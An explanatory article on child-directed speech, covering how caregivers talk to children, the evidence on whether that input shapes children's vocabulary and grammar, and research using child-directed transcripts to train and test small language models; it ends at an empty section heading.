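# Child-directed speech and training data: can the choice and order of text shape what a language model learns?

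## What is child-directed speech, and how can it be compared with training data?

Child-directed speech is the way adults talk to young children. Compared with talk between adults, it has shorter and simpler utterances and more repetition, and it keeps to everyday topics and the child's immediate surroundings. Linguists have described it since at least the 1960s, largely to find out whether it helps children learn their language. More recently it has interested researchers who build language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model learns vocabulary and grammar from a large collection of text called a corpus. Corpus curation is the work of deciding which texts go into the corpus, and in what proportions, form and order. If the way caregivers talk makes a language easier to learn, text with the same properties might be good training material too. Separately, such text might lead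 a model to learn something different, which is harder to test.

### How adults talk to children

Some of what sets this speech apart is the sound. Adults slow down and exaggerate the rise and fall of their pitch, and infants prefer listening to speech of that kind, as Bunzeck, Duran and Zarrieß (2025) report in the survey of earlier work in *Do Construction Distributions Shape Formal Language Learning In German BabyLMs?* (A BabyLM is a language model trained on roughly as much text as a child hears.)

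The sentences in child-directed speech are also unusual. Cameron-Faulkner, Lieven and Tomasello (2003), in *A construction based analysis of child directed speech*, sorted the utterances of twelve English-speaking mothers by type. Cameron-Faulkner and Hickey (2011), in *Form and function in Irish child directed speech*, later put the sample at about 17,000 utterances. Only about 15% of the utterances had the subject-verb-object order that textbooks treat as the basic English sentence, as in "The dog chased the cat". Most were questions, commands, fragments, or sentences built around a form of "be", such as "That's a lorry".

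The mothers also began many of their utterances in the same few ways. Just over half (51%) opened with one of 52 short phrases, such as "Are you ...", "Let's ..." and "What did ...", and 45% opened with one of only 17 words. Linguists call such an opening a frame, meaning a fixed string of words followed by a slot for something new. The share of speech that frames cover depends on how they are counted. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, put the figure from the 2003 study at over 65%, well above the 51% in that study's abstract. Stoll, Abbot-Smith and Lieven (2009), in *Lexically Restricted Utterances in Russian, German, and English Child-Directed Speech*, reanalysed speech from six of the twelve mothers and counted as a frame any opening of one to three words that a mother used at least four times in about 1,400 utterances.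 By that rule, 86% of the mothers' utterances began with a frame, and 64% began with a frame that at least half of the mothers shared.

English has rigid word order, which could explain some of this repetition. Russian is a good check, because its grammar permits all 24 orderings of the four words in "I saw my brother". Stoll and colleagues still found frames at the start of 70% of Russian mothers' utterances and 80% of German mothers' utterances. The Russian frames were shorter, usually a single word. The repetition evidently depends on grammar, but also on the narrow range of things an adult has to say to a two-year-old.

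Some linguists think frames help children start learning grammar. In their account, called usage-based theory, a child can learn "That's a ..." as a block, fill the slot with different nouns, and learn the abstract pattern much later. There is some evidence that frames at least help children recognise words. Stoll and colleagues cite an experiment by Fernald and Hurtado in which 18-month-olds understood a word faster in "Look at the doggie!" than in "Look! Doggie!".

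These proportions vary with the activity. Bunzeck and colleagues report that toy play brings out the most questions, mealtimes bring out commands, and reading a book together brings out more complex sentences. Questions and commands also become less frequent as the child gets older.

### From speech to transcripts

Most child-directed training text comes from CHILDES, a public archive of transcribed conversations with children. As Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, the archive also contains what the children said. In the German CHILDES text that Bunzeck and colleagues collected, children produced about 1.5 million of the 5.1 million words. Some experimenters delete the children's lines before training, and others keep them.

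In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on CHILDES with models trained on Wikipedia. They kept only the adults' side of the French and German CHILDES corpora, and for English they used an existing corpus of child-directed speech. Sentences in English CHILDES average 6.1 words, against 24.9 in Wikipedia. The type/token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the number of all words, is 0.005 for CHILDES and 0.026 for Wikipedia. Each corpus held 4.3 million words, so the ratios correspond to roughly 20,000 different words in CHILDES and 110,000 in Wikipedia. The equal size matters because the ratio falls as a corpus grows. Phrases also repeat more often in CHILDES, where 27.5% of three-word sequences are distinct, compared with 68.2% in Wikipedia. About 40% of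 the English CHILDES text consists of questions, which are rare even in children's books.

A transcript contains the words but very little else, omitting the pitch, pace and setting of the speech. A child who hears "Where's the ball?" can usually look for a ball, while a model has only the words. A caregiver can also adjust the next sentence in response to the child's answer, whereas a fixed corpus stays the same whatever the model has or hasn't learned. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) lists both the link between words and the perceived world and social interaction among the possible explanations for children's efficiency. If a model gains nothing from CHILDES, that doesn't show that a child gains nothing from being talked to, because the experiment tested only the wording.

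CHILDES is also narrower than caregiver input, which is all the language a child hears from the people who look after them, including books read aloud and conversations between caregivers. The training corpus in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (2026) partly accounts for this by adding simplified written text to transcribed speech, to approximate shared reading and exposure to media. Bazin and colleagues found that researchers don't agree on the right proportions.

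### How a model learns from text, and how researchers test it

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training, in which the model learns to predict words. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then changes the model's internal numbers slightly so that the token that actually occurs would get a higher probability next time. Nobody labels nouns or explains agreement, and the model acquires whatever grammar it does because grammar helps with prediction.

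There are two common versions of the task. In next-word prediction, the method behind the GPT models, the model has access only to the words that come before. In masked-word prediction, the method behind BERT and RoBERTa, the procedure hides some words and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. A next-word model also gives a probability for a whole sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of its words:

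$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

For masked models researchers approximate this by hiding the words of the sentence in turn.

Researchers can use these probabilities to test a model's grammar without asking it questions. Each test uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The pilot smiles" and "The pilot smile". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP, the standard English collection, has 67 types of pair covering 12 areas of grammar. Zorro has 23 types and uses words found in speech to children.

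The choice of words in a test can affect which model scores higher. In the English corpora of Padovani and colleagues, "daddy" occurs 7,028 times in CHILDES and 5 times in Wikipedia, while "president" occurs 49 times in CHILDES and 1,473 times in Wikipedia. A test that often used "president" would favour the Wikipedia model for reasons unrelated to syntax. Bazin and colleagues repeat a more basic objection, that the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its meaning and so is an imperfect measure of grammar. Minimal pairs are still the most common test, and most of the scores in this field come from them.

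### How much a child hears, and how much a model gets

According to Frank (2026) in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, pretrained the larger version of its V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 800,000 tokens for every word heard by even a three-year-old at the upper bound. Some tokens are only pieces of words, so the ratio in words is lower, but it is still very large. The gap has widened quickly. The BabyLM Challenge's website (BabyLM, 2026) still uses an older comparison with Chinchilla, a model trained on 1.4 trillion words, or well over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

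The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest, begun in 2023, to train the best model on a child-sized amount of text. Entrants may use at most 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) set out the current rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, along with the make-up of the corpus that the organisers supply:

| Source | Kind of text | Words |
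|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Child-directed speech | 28.4 million |
| Project Gutenberg | Children's stories | 25.5 million |
| OpenSubtitles | Film subtitles | 21.8 million |
| Simple English Wikipedia | Simplified encyclopedia articles | 15.3 million |
| British National Corpus | Dialogue | 7.6 million |
| Switchboard | Dialogue | 0.2 million |

Child-directed speech makes up a little over a quarter of the BabyLM Challenge's standard corpus, but entrants are free to replace any of the corpus, and many do. Bazin and colleagues estimate that child-directed speech made up about 10% of the training text of a winning model in the second contest, and a winner in the third used none. Success in the challenge is therefore evidence about learning from little text, but not, by itself, about learning from the kind of text that children hear.

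Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition. A model may process at most 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the main one, counting repeats, which usually allows ten passes over the training text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that extra passes had improved scores in 2024, which favoured teams with more computing power, and that no child hears the same input dozens or hundreds of times. Bazin and colleagues object that ten passes is still generous compared with what a child hears.

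### Which rule, and three effects to keep apart

A test score does not show which rule a learner has formed. For example, the English yes/no question for "The boy is happy" is "Is the boy happy?" A learner who has encountered thousands of such pairs could have formed either of two rules. A linear rule, based on word order, moves the first "is" to the front. A hierarchical rule, based on phrase structure, moves the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give the same results for short sentences like this one, but different results for "The boy who is smiling is happy". The subject of that sentence is "the boy who is smiling", so the main clause's "is" is the second one. The hierarchical rule therefore produces "Is the boy who is smiling happy?", while the linear rule produces "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

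Generalisation here means the rule a learner applies to new cases when the data it has seen fit more than one rule. Linguists have argued for decades about how English speakers settle on the hierarchical rule. In Bunzeck and colleagues' summary, Chomsky held that children's input never contains the sentences that would decide between the rules, while Pullum and Scholz found that it frequently does. If the input fits both rules, the learner must have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer one over the other. Chomsky took that bias to be innate and specific to language. Language models have no obvious equivalent, which is why so many experiments use them to test whether the right text could lead a learner to the hierarchical rule without it.

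A change in the training text could affect how fast a model learns, the final score it reaches, or which rules it learns. Suppose two identical models train on equal amounts of text, one on CHILDES and one on Wikipedia. The CHILDES model might reach 70% on a grammar test after two million words and the Wikipedia model after four million, with both finishing at 80%. Or one might finish at 80% and the other at 70%, however long they train. Or they might finish with the same score but have learned different rules for forming questions.

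Results on one of these are easy to mistake for results on another. Bunzeck and colleagues found that the mix of sentence types in German training text changed how steeply the learning curves rose but had little effect on final accuracy, so a researcher who tested the models only once, early in training, could have mistaken a difference in speed for a difference in final accuracy. Measuring speed requires repeated tests, so the BabyLM organisers ask entrants to submit copies of the model saved at set points during training. Testing which rule a model has chosen requires test sentences on which the candidate rules disagree, like the one about the smiling boy, and training text in which questions of that form do not already supply the answer.

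## Does caregivers' speech change how many words children learn?

A toddler can't learn the word "lorry" without hearing someone use it, so caregivers' speech limits a child's vocabulary. Researchers dispute whether ordinary differences between families, in how much adults talk and how varied their words are, affect how fast children learn words or how many they end up knowing. Most of the evidence is correlational, and only a few studies have changed how parents talk and then measured what their children learned.

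### The 30-million-word gap

In the 1960s two American researchers, Betty Hart and Todd Risley, ran a preschool programme for poor children in Kansas City. They found it easy to teach the children new words, but they could not raise the rate at which the children went on learning words by themselves, and a year later the advantage had washed out. Suspecting that the difference began earlier, at home, they recorded 42 families for an hour a month, from when the child was seven to nine months old until the age of three. They set out the averages in AFT's *The Early Catastrophe*, an extract from their 1995 book in a teachers' union's magazine:

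| Group | Families | Words heard per hour | Child's recorded vocabulary at about 3 | Projected words heard by age 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 13 | 2,153 | 1,116 | 45 million |
| Working-class | 23 | 1,251 | 749 | 26 million |
| On welfare | 6 | 616 | 525 | 13 million |

The last column is an extrapolation. Hart and Risley multiplied the hourly rates by 5,200 waking hours a year, and then by four years. The difference between the top and bottom groups is the "30 million word gap":

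$$(2{,}153 - 616) \times 5{,}200 \times 4 \approx 32 \text{ million words}$$

The calculation assumes that families talk for 14 hours a day the same way they did during the one hour a month when an observer was present. The low figure also depends on six families, all of them African American. Only one of the 13 professional families was African American, so the groups differed in more than income. Hart and Risley called their estimate a first approximation, and argued that the gap would still be very large if they had overestimated by half.

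In *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds* (2019), Sperry, Sperry and Miller tested the claim on home observations of 42 children in five American communities. The central comparison also appears in their companion article, *Language Does Matter* (2018). Among low-income African American families in the Black Belt, a region of the American South, the main caregivers spoke 1,838 words an hour to their children, three times the rate in Hart and Risley's welfare group and not far below the rate in their professional group. When Sperry and colleagues also counted other relatives' speech and everything else the child could hear, the gap disappeared.

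In *Language Matters*, Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues replied that Sperry and colleagues had observed no professional families and so could not have measured the gap between the extremes. They added that poor families can vary widely and still differ from rich families on average. They also cited a language test of more than 250 children aged three to five, in which children whose caregivers had no bachelor's degree scored lower on vocabulary. Sperry and colleagues conceded that they had not observed professional families or measured what the children learned. Their figures do make it hard to treat 616 words an hour as typical of poor families. But they don't show whether children in the five communities learned words equally well, and the test scores don't explain why some children knew fewer words.

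The gap is smaller when researchers pool many studies. Dailey and Bergelson (2021), in *Language input to infants of different socioeconomic statuses*, found a correlation of 0.34 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) between a family's social class and the amount of speech adults address to the infant, but only 0.09 for all the speech around the infant. Bergelson (2024), in *Supporting Early Language by Supporting Systemic Solutions*, puts the difference at about 350 words an hour, compared with about 1,500 in Hart and Risley's data. The 350-word difference was not statistically significant. By Hart and Risley's arithmetic, it would come to about 7 million words by the age of four.

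### Speech to the child, overheard speech and variety

Part of this dispute is about whether overheard speech helps children learn words. Golinkoff and colleagues think it does little for a child who is just starting to talk. They cite two studies from 2013, one by Weisleder and Fernald and one by Shneidman and colleagues. In both, the amount of speech addressed to a child predicted the child's later vocabulary, but the amount the child could overhear did not.

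Golinkoff and colleagues explain the difference mainly by attention. A toddler who overhears two adults has to stop playing and work out what they are talking about, whereas a caregiver who speaks to the toddler often names something the toddler is already looking at. The explanation is plausible, but these studies compared different families, and parents who talk to their children a lot may also help them in other ways.

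The kind of speech that best predicts vocabulary also seems to change with age. The main evidence is Rowe's 2012 study, which recorded 50 parents and children at 18, 30 and 42 months and measured vocabulary a year after each recording, as described in *Exploring the relationships among language input-output, vocabulary knowledge, and English Reading development*. At 18 months, the total number of words a parent used predicted the child's later vocabulary. By 30 months, the number of different words predicted it, but the total did not. Dale, Tosto and colleagues (2015), in *Why does parental language input style predict child language development?*, add that in the fourth year the best predictor was talk about things outside the here and now, such as stories and explanations. Rowe controlled for social class, the amount of speech and the child's earlier vocabulary, which rules out some other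 explanations but not all. If the pattern is causal, 18-month-olds and three-year-olds benefit most from different kinds of speech.

### Day-long recordings

An hour of observation is a small sample, and families may talk differently with an observer in the room. Researchers now often use LENA, a small recorder that a child wears all day, with software that estimates who is speaking and how much. The recordings show that the amount of adult speech varies widely between families. The 88 infants in *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* heard an average of 15,152 adult words in 12 hours, but one heard 2,720 and another 37,599.

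*Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than 40,000 hours of LENA recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months from 12 countries. For every 100 additional adult vocalisations an hour, children produced 27 more of their own, and that figure rose by 16 with each year of age. On a standardised scale, the effect of adult talk was 0.26, compared with 0.65 for the child's age. The mother's education predicted neither how much children vocalised nor how much adults talked. However, *The education word gap emerges by 18 months* describes a difference by education among 255 Australian families, also from LENA recordings.

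Bergelson and colleagues measured how much children vocalised, whether in babbles, words or whole sentences, not how many words they knew. They defend the measure by noting that it correlated strongly with vocabulary in a separate group of children. Their software couldn't distinguish speech to the child from speech between adults. The study is therefore strong evidence that children who hear more talk also talk more, but only indirect evidence about vocabulary.

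### Talkative children and shared genes

Even a perfect measure of vocabulary would not show whether hearing more speech causes children to learn more words. Talkative children may draw more speech out of adults. Parents who are good with language may also both talk to their children more and pass on genes that help them learn it.

Dailey and Bergelson, in *Talking to talkers*, found signs that children influence how much adults talk. In recordings of infants aged 6 to 17 months, caregivers talked more to infants who had begun to talk than to those who had not, a large difference of almost one standard deviation. In the data from 12 countries, however, adults did not talk more around older children, even though older children vocalise much more than younger ones. Adults also talked about as much around children with language delays, or at risk of them, as around other children. Bergelson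 and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that children drive the correlation, though they say they can't rule it out.

Researchers can use twins to estimate the role of genes. Dale and colleagues analysed questionnaires from the families of 8,395 pairs of twins in England and Wales. Parents reported how often they read with each twin, shared rhymes and songs, taught directions and talked while doing chores. They also reported each twin's vocabulary and grammar at three and four, and researchers tested some of the twins at home at four and a half. The correlations between the parents' talk and the children's language ranged from 0.22 to 0.27.

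Dale and colleagues then compared identical twins, who have the same DNA, with non-identical twins, who are about half as similar genetically. If a child's genes made no difference to how parents talk, parents would treat identical twins no more alike than non-identical ones. In fact the scores for parents' talk at age three correlated at 0.85 within identical pairs and 0.70 within non-identical pairs. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the variation that genes account for:

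$$h^2 \approx 2 \times (0.85 - 0.70) = 0.30$$

The same parents raise both twins, so this 30% must reflect genetic differences between the children. Dale and colleagues used a similar comparison to estimate how much of the *link* between parents' talk and children's language came from genes. The estimates ranged from 20% to 73%, with a median of 40%. They were lowest when parents rated the child's language and highest when researchers tested it.

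Dale and colleagues used the order of events to study who was influencing whom. Parents' talk when the child was three predicted the child's language at four, with a correlation of 0.13 after allowing for the child's language at three. The figure for the child's language predicting the parents' later talk was 0.07. Influence probably runs both ways, and perhaps more from parent to child. All these figures depend on parents' descriptions of their own behaviour, which may be inaccurate. For the second twin, parents reported only whether they did each thing more or less than with the first.

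Adoption removes the genetic link between parent and child. Bergelson and colleagues cite a study of adopted children aged 15 to 73 months. In that study, the length of mothers' utterances, the variety of their words, or both predicted the size of the children's vocabularies. Shared genes therefore can't explain the whole correlation, although an adopted child who talks a lot could still lead a parent to talk more.

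### Coaching parents

A randomised trial deals with both problems, because chance decides which parents receive coaching. Naja Ferjan Ramírez and colleagues ran one with 71 English-speaking families, published as *Parent coaching increases conversational turns and advances infant language development* (2020). They encouraged parents to take more conversational turns with their infants and to use parentese, the slow, high-pitched style with exaggerated intonation. Every child wore a recorder for two whole days at 6, 10, 14 and 18 months, according to the University of Washington's *Not just baby talk* (2020). Coached parents took more turns with their children, and their children's language was more advanced at 18 months. Ferjan Ramirez (2019) reported in a conference poster that parents from a wide range of social backgrounds responded to the coaching.

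This trial is better evidence of a cause than any of the correlations above, but the coaches changed turn-taking, tone and attention to the child together, so it can't isolate the effect of hearing more or different words. Most of what the coaches taught would also be missing from a transcript.

Huber and colleagues later followed the children to 30 months. According to the summary in *Shaping linguistic input in parent‐infant interactions*, children whose parents had increased their turn-taking more had larger vocabularies and faster vocabulary growth. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between coached and uncoached families, because the parents who responded most to the coaching were not selected at random.

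Other trials have had mixed results. Bergelson describes one, by McGillion and colleagues, in which coaching produced an early gain that had faded by the age of two. Parents may go back to their old habits. In *Impact of a Brief Group Intervention to Enhance Parenting*, parents of infants in the fuller version of a programme called smalltalk used more descriptive language than other parents after 12 weeks, with an effect size of 0.63. At 32 weeks, observers found no difference between the two groups of parents in how they behaved.

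Bergelson also summarises two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. Jeong and colleagues found moderate benefits for children's language, which were larger in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. Heidlage and colleagues found gains in the language children produced but not in the language they understood. This could mean coaching sometimes gets children to say more of the words they already know. Recordings are less prone to bias than the parent reports of vocabulary that many researchers rely on, because parents know whether they have had coaching.

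### Communities where adults rarely speak to infants

Much of this research comes from Western households where adults treat babies as conversation partners. Tseltal Maya mothers in southern Mexico carry their infants on their backs for most of the day and seldom speak to them. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) cites an estimate that Tseltal children under three hear 3.63 minutes of speech an hour addressed to them and 21 minutes addressed to other people. Toddlers in another Maya community, in Yucatán, heard 55 utterances an hour addressed to them, compared with 605 for toddlers in Chicago. Yet anthropologists report that children in such communities reach basic language milestones at similar ages to children elsewhere.

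If infants depended on speech addressed to them to learn words, Tseltal infants should understand very few. Foushee and Srinivasan tested 21 Tseltal infants aged 5 to 15 months who could not yet walk. Each infant sat on the mother's lap in front of two screens showing different pictures, such as a baby and an ear of corn. The mother kept her eyes closed and repeated a sentence she heard through headphones, which named one of the pictures. The score was a picture's share of looking time when the mother named it, minus its share when she named the other picture.

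The 21 infants averaged 0.11, and 17 scored above zero. The average rose from 0.04 among the youngest to 0.25 at 14 to 16 months. An earlier study of American infants that used the same kind of test found 0.07 at six to nine months and 0.29 at 14 to 16 months.

Tseltal infants might have learned those nouns from the little speech they do receive. Foushee and Srinivasan therefore ran a second experiment with greeting terms that adults use only with one another, such as the term for an older man. The infants looked more at the correct face after hearing the term, but this evidence is weaker. Only 15 infants provided enough data for the original score, and their average of 0.14 was not statistically significant. A second analysis, which could include more infants, gave a clearly significant result. However, it counted looking in 20-millisecond slices, and neighbouring slices are so alike that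 this can make a result seem more certain than it is.

Golinkoff and colleagues had objected that children learn from overheard speech mainly in laboratories, where nothing competes for their attention, but the Tseltal infants learned words without that advantage. Foushee and Srinivasan tested only eight pairs of common nouns, too few to estimate vocabulary size, and did not set out to compare Tseltal and American children. Their results suggest that infants can start learning words with very little speech addressed to them, though more of it might speed up their learning. *Beyond adult speech* suggests that other children may also make up for some of the missing adult speech, since older children's speech to younger ones can have some of the same features.

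### How large is the effect?

None of these studies reliably estimates how many extra words a child learns for each thousand that a caregiver adds, but the twin data give a rough sense of scale. Parents' reported talk and children's language have correlations of 0.22 to 0.27. Squaring these gives the proportion of variation that the two measures share, which is 5% to 7%. If genes produce 40% of the link, the remaining correlation is only about 0.15, and some of that will come from other things that families share, such as income.

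Questionnaires probably understate the effect. Bergelson cites a meta-analysis by Anderson and colleagues that found a moderate to large association between several features of parents' speech and children's language, but most such studies can't separate the effect of the speech from the effect of the genes parents and children share. Caregivers' behaviour probably does have a causal effect on vocabulary, with ordinary differences between families probably making a modest difference. The best evidence for a causal effect comes from the adoption study and the more successful coaching trials.

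The trials mostly concern how fast children learn words. Ferjan Ramírez and colleagues found coached children ahead at 18 months, but the follow-up ended at 30 months, when children still have most of their vocabulary to learn. Hart and Risley followed 29 of their children to the age of nine or ten, and found that the rate of vocabulary growth at three correlated at 0.58 with later scores on a picture vocabulary test. Early differences can evidently persist, but Hart and Risley only observed the families, so genes, schooling or income could explain the persistence as well as the parents' speech could.

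## Does caregivers' speech change the grammar children form?

Children can learn a word like "lorry" by hearing it, but to learn a grammar they have to form rules, because most of the sentences they will need are new. Caregivers' speech could affect when those rules appear, so that one two-year-old starts saying "can" and "will" months before another. It could also affect what the rules are, so that two children who both say "can" and "will" use them to form questions in different ways. The evidence for an effect on timing is fairly good. There is less evidence about the rules themselves, and much of it comes from children whose language became more regular than the language around them.

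### Mothers' questions and children's auxiliary verbs

In the 1970s, psychologists studying whether child-directed speech teaches grammar often called this speech motherese. In *The current status of the motherese hypothesis*, Gleitman, Newport and Gleitman (1984) distinguish two claims. The strong claim is that children can't learn without the restricted set of sentences that mothers use. The weaker claim is that the more mothers restrict their sentences, the faster children learn and the fewer errors they make.

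The same three researchers had already looked for such effects in *Mother, I'd rather do it myself* (1977). They recorded 15 mothers at home with children aged 12 to 27 months, and returned six months later. They measured features of each mother's speech at the first visit, such as the length of her sentences and the share that were questions or commands. They then measured how much the child's language had grown between visits. One measure was how often the child's verb phrases contained an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "will".

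A simple correlation between mothers' speech and children's language growth could mislead. Gleitman and colleagues compare it to the correlation between how steeply a mother looks down at her child and how fast the child grows. Mothers look down more steeply at smaller children, who also grow faster, so the angle predicts growth without causing it. Mothers may likewise speak most simply to the youngest children, whose language is growing fastest for other reasons.

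Newport and colleagues dealt with this by using partial correlation, which removes the part of a correlation that some further variable explains. If $m$ is the simplicity of the mother's speech, $g$ the child's growth and $y$ how young the child is, the formula is:

$$r_{mg \cdot y} = \frac{r_{mg} - r_{my}\,r_{gy}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{my}^2)(1 - r_{gy}^2)}}$$

Suppose simple speech correlates with growth at 0.56, and youth correlates with simple speech at 0.8 and with growth at 0.7. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.56 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0, so age accounts for the whole apparent effect. Newport and colleagues controlled for both the child's age and starting level.

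One large correlation remained: the more yes/no questions a mother asked, the faster her child's use of auxiliaries grew (partial correlation 0.88). The other significant effects were smaller and involved only little grammatical words and endings, or sentence length, which those words increase. Nothing in the mothers' speech significantly predicted growth in the number of verbs or noun phrases in the children's sentences. The length and complexity of the mothers' sentences had no significant effect on any of the measures.

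Yes/no questions probably help because they make the auxiliary easy to hear. In "Will you pass the salt?" "will" comes first and is pronounced in full, whereas in "You'll pass the salt" it shrinks to a single consonant. But Gleitman and colleagues point out that children first put the auxiliary in the middle of the sentence, as in "You will pass the salt", rather than copying the order of the questions. They even say "What you will pass?", an order adults almost never use. The mothers' questions may therefore have helped the children notice auxiliaries without determining where the children put them.

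### The dispute over simple speech

Furrow, Nelson and Benedict (1979) came to a very different conclusion in *Mothers' speech to children and syntactic development*. They objected that the 1977 analysis assumed that a mother's speech has the same effect on a one-year-old as on a two-year-old. If commands helped children at one stage and not at another, the effect could disappear when researchers pooled the ages. They followed seven firstborn children from 18 to 27 months. Six of the seven were still speaking in single words at the start, so Furrow and colleagues treated them as equal and used simple correlations.

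Furrow and colleagues also found that mothers' yes/no questions predicted children's use of auxiliaries, but they found many other effects. For example, children's language grew faster when their mothers used shorter sentences and fewer pronouns. They concluded that mothers help their children by choosing simple constructions.

Gleitman and colleagues accepted the objection about age, but not the conclusion. Furrow and colleagues had only 100 utterances from each mother, and two of the seven children accounted for almost all the variation on some of the most important measures. Some children also understood more than others, so they were less equal than they seemed. Several correlations also made little sense. The more verbs a mother used, the fewer her child came to use, while mothers who often said things like "mm-hmm" had children who used more verbs.

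The 1984 paper therefore reanalysed 12 of the original children in two narrower age groups of six. Each group yielded 55 correlations, and about three of these would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. Gleitman and colleagues split the transcripts into odd and even pages and kept only the significant correlations that held up in both halves. Without the correction for the child's starting level, mothers' complex speech seemed to slow the older group's progress, much as Furrow and colleagues had found, but none of those correlations held up in both halves.

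Two of the correlations that passed, both about 0.9, matter for the dispute. In the older group, yes/no questions again predicted growth in auxiliaries. In the younger group, children's use of auxiliaries grew faster when their mothers used more clauses per sentence, the opposite of what Furrow and colleagues would predict. However, a correlation of 0.99 between how unintelligible a mother was and how fast her child's use of verbs grew also passed. Gleitman and colleagues called that result garbage, and it's a good reason to be wary of any correlation from six children. All three analyses agree on yes/no questions, but they cover only 22 children in total and don't settle whether simpler speech helps or hinders.

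### Teachers and storybooks

Huttenlocher, Vasilyeva, Cymerman and Levine (2002), in *Language input and child syntax*, found that parents who used a larger share of sentences with several clauses had children who were better at such sentences. Shared genes could explain some of this resemblance, as they do for vocabulary. The study also looked at preschool teachers, who normally aren't related to their pupils. Over a school year, children's understanding of complex sentences improved more in classes where the teacher's own speech was more complex.

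Teachers' speech was not related to how well the children did at the start of the year. That makes it unlikely that the teachers were adjusting their speech to more advanced classes, or that the most able children had ended up with the most articulate teachers. Teachers who use complex sentences may still be better teachers in other ways.

In an experiment reported in *Effects of language intervention on syntactic skill levels in preschoolers*, Vasilyeva, Huttenlocher and Waterfall (2006) read stories to four-year-olds over ten sessions. One group heard stories with many passive sentences ("The cat was chased by the dog"), which English-speaking adults seldom use with young children. The other group heard stories with mostly active sentences. The children who heard the passives later produced more passives, made fewer mistakes with them and understood them better.

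This is the clearest evidence that input affects children's grammar, because the experimenters controlled what each group heard. However, it shows an effect on timing, since the children learned the ordinary English passive sooner, and English-speaking children eventually master it anyway. The result also complicates the idea that caregivers help by keeping their speech simple, because the children benefited from hearing a construction that most adults avoid when talking to children.

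### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Even a child who has heard many sentences still has to work out the rules behind them. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which linguists associate above all with Noam Chomsky, starts from the fact that any finite set of sentences fits many different grammars. Children who grow up with the same language still learn much the same rules. If the sentences they hear don't determine those rules, then something in the children must lead them to the same ones.

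Yes/no questions are the standard example, because short ones fit both a rule about word order and a rule about phrase structure. Gleitman and colleagues add a third rule a child might adopt, that *any* auxiliary in a sentence may move to the front. A child who followed it would produce some ungrammatical questions but would never hear a sentence that conflicted with it, because every correct question also has an auxiliary at the front. Only a correction would reveal the mistake, and parents do not reliably correct grammar. When they do object to a sentence, it may be because the sentence was untrue or rude.

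On this view, simplified speech could even hinder children, because a child who heard only single-clause sentences would have no evidence to distinguish a word-order rule from a phrase-structure rule. Gleitman and colleagues conclude that children either learn from complex sentences early on or have an innate preference for rules based on structure. They argue that adding complex sentences later might not be enough, because the child may already have formed the wrong rule.

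Chomsky's nativist account attributes that preference to innate constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar. According to Bazin and colleagues' summary of the argument, statistical learning from correct examples can't be sufficient without these constraints. Usage-based linguists reply that children hear more useful evidence than nativists assume and have powerful general abilities for finding patterns. If children generalise gradually from frames, they never have to choose between two abstract rules without evidence.

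Both sides can accept that children have some inductive bias, because no learner can generalise without one. They disagree mainly about whether this bias is specific to language.

### Do children ever try the word-order rule?

In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, Crain and Nakayama (1987) tested the nativist prediction on 30 children aged three to five. They asked the children to question a Jabba the Hutt doll, using prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." A child with a word-order rule would move the first "is" to the front and say "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" None of the children made that mistake.

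The children made many other errors, especially adding an extra auxiliary: "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" This error is a problem for the nativist interpretation because the first "is" could be a copy of either of the other two, so a child might have applied the word-order rule and forgotten to delete the original. Crain and Nakayama therefore ran a second experiment on the errors, and again concluded that the children were using phrase structure. In a third, they found that the meaning of the subject made no difference to the rule children applied, which counts against the idea that children begin with a rule based on meaning, such as one about people who do things.

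Usage-based researchers reply that the error may be rare because English speakers hardly ever say "who watching". A child who had learned which words tend to follow which would avoid the mistake without knowing anything about clauses. They also say that children do sometimes make it. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is Structure Dependence an Innate Constraint?*, ran similar experiments and recorded occasional errors of the type that Crain and Nakayama had not found. The pattern of extra auxiliaries also suggested that children were sensitive to which words they had heard together.

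A handful of errors weakens the claim that children never consider a word-order rule, but it doesn't show that they hold one, since a child might lose track of a long sentence. The children were also at least three years old and had heard millions of words, so even a perfect score could not have shown that their preference for structure was innate. Partly for this reason, researchers later tried the same questions on language models, whose training text they can inspect.

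### When children's grammar is more regular than their input

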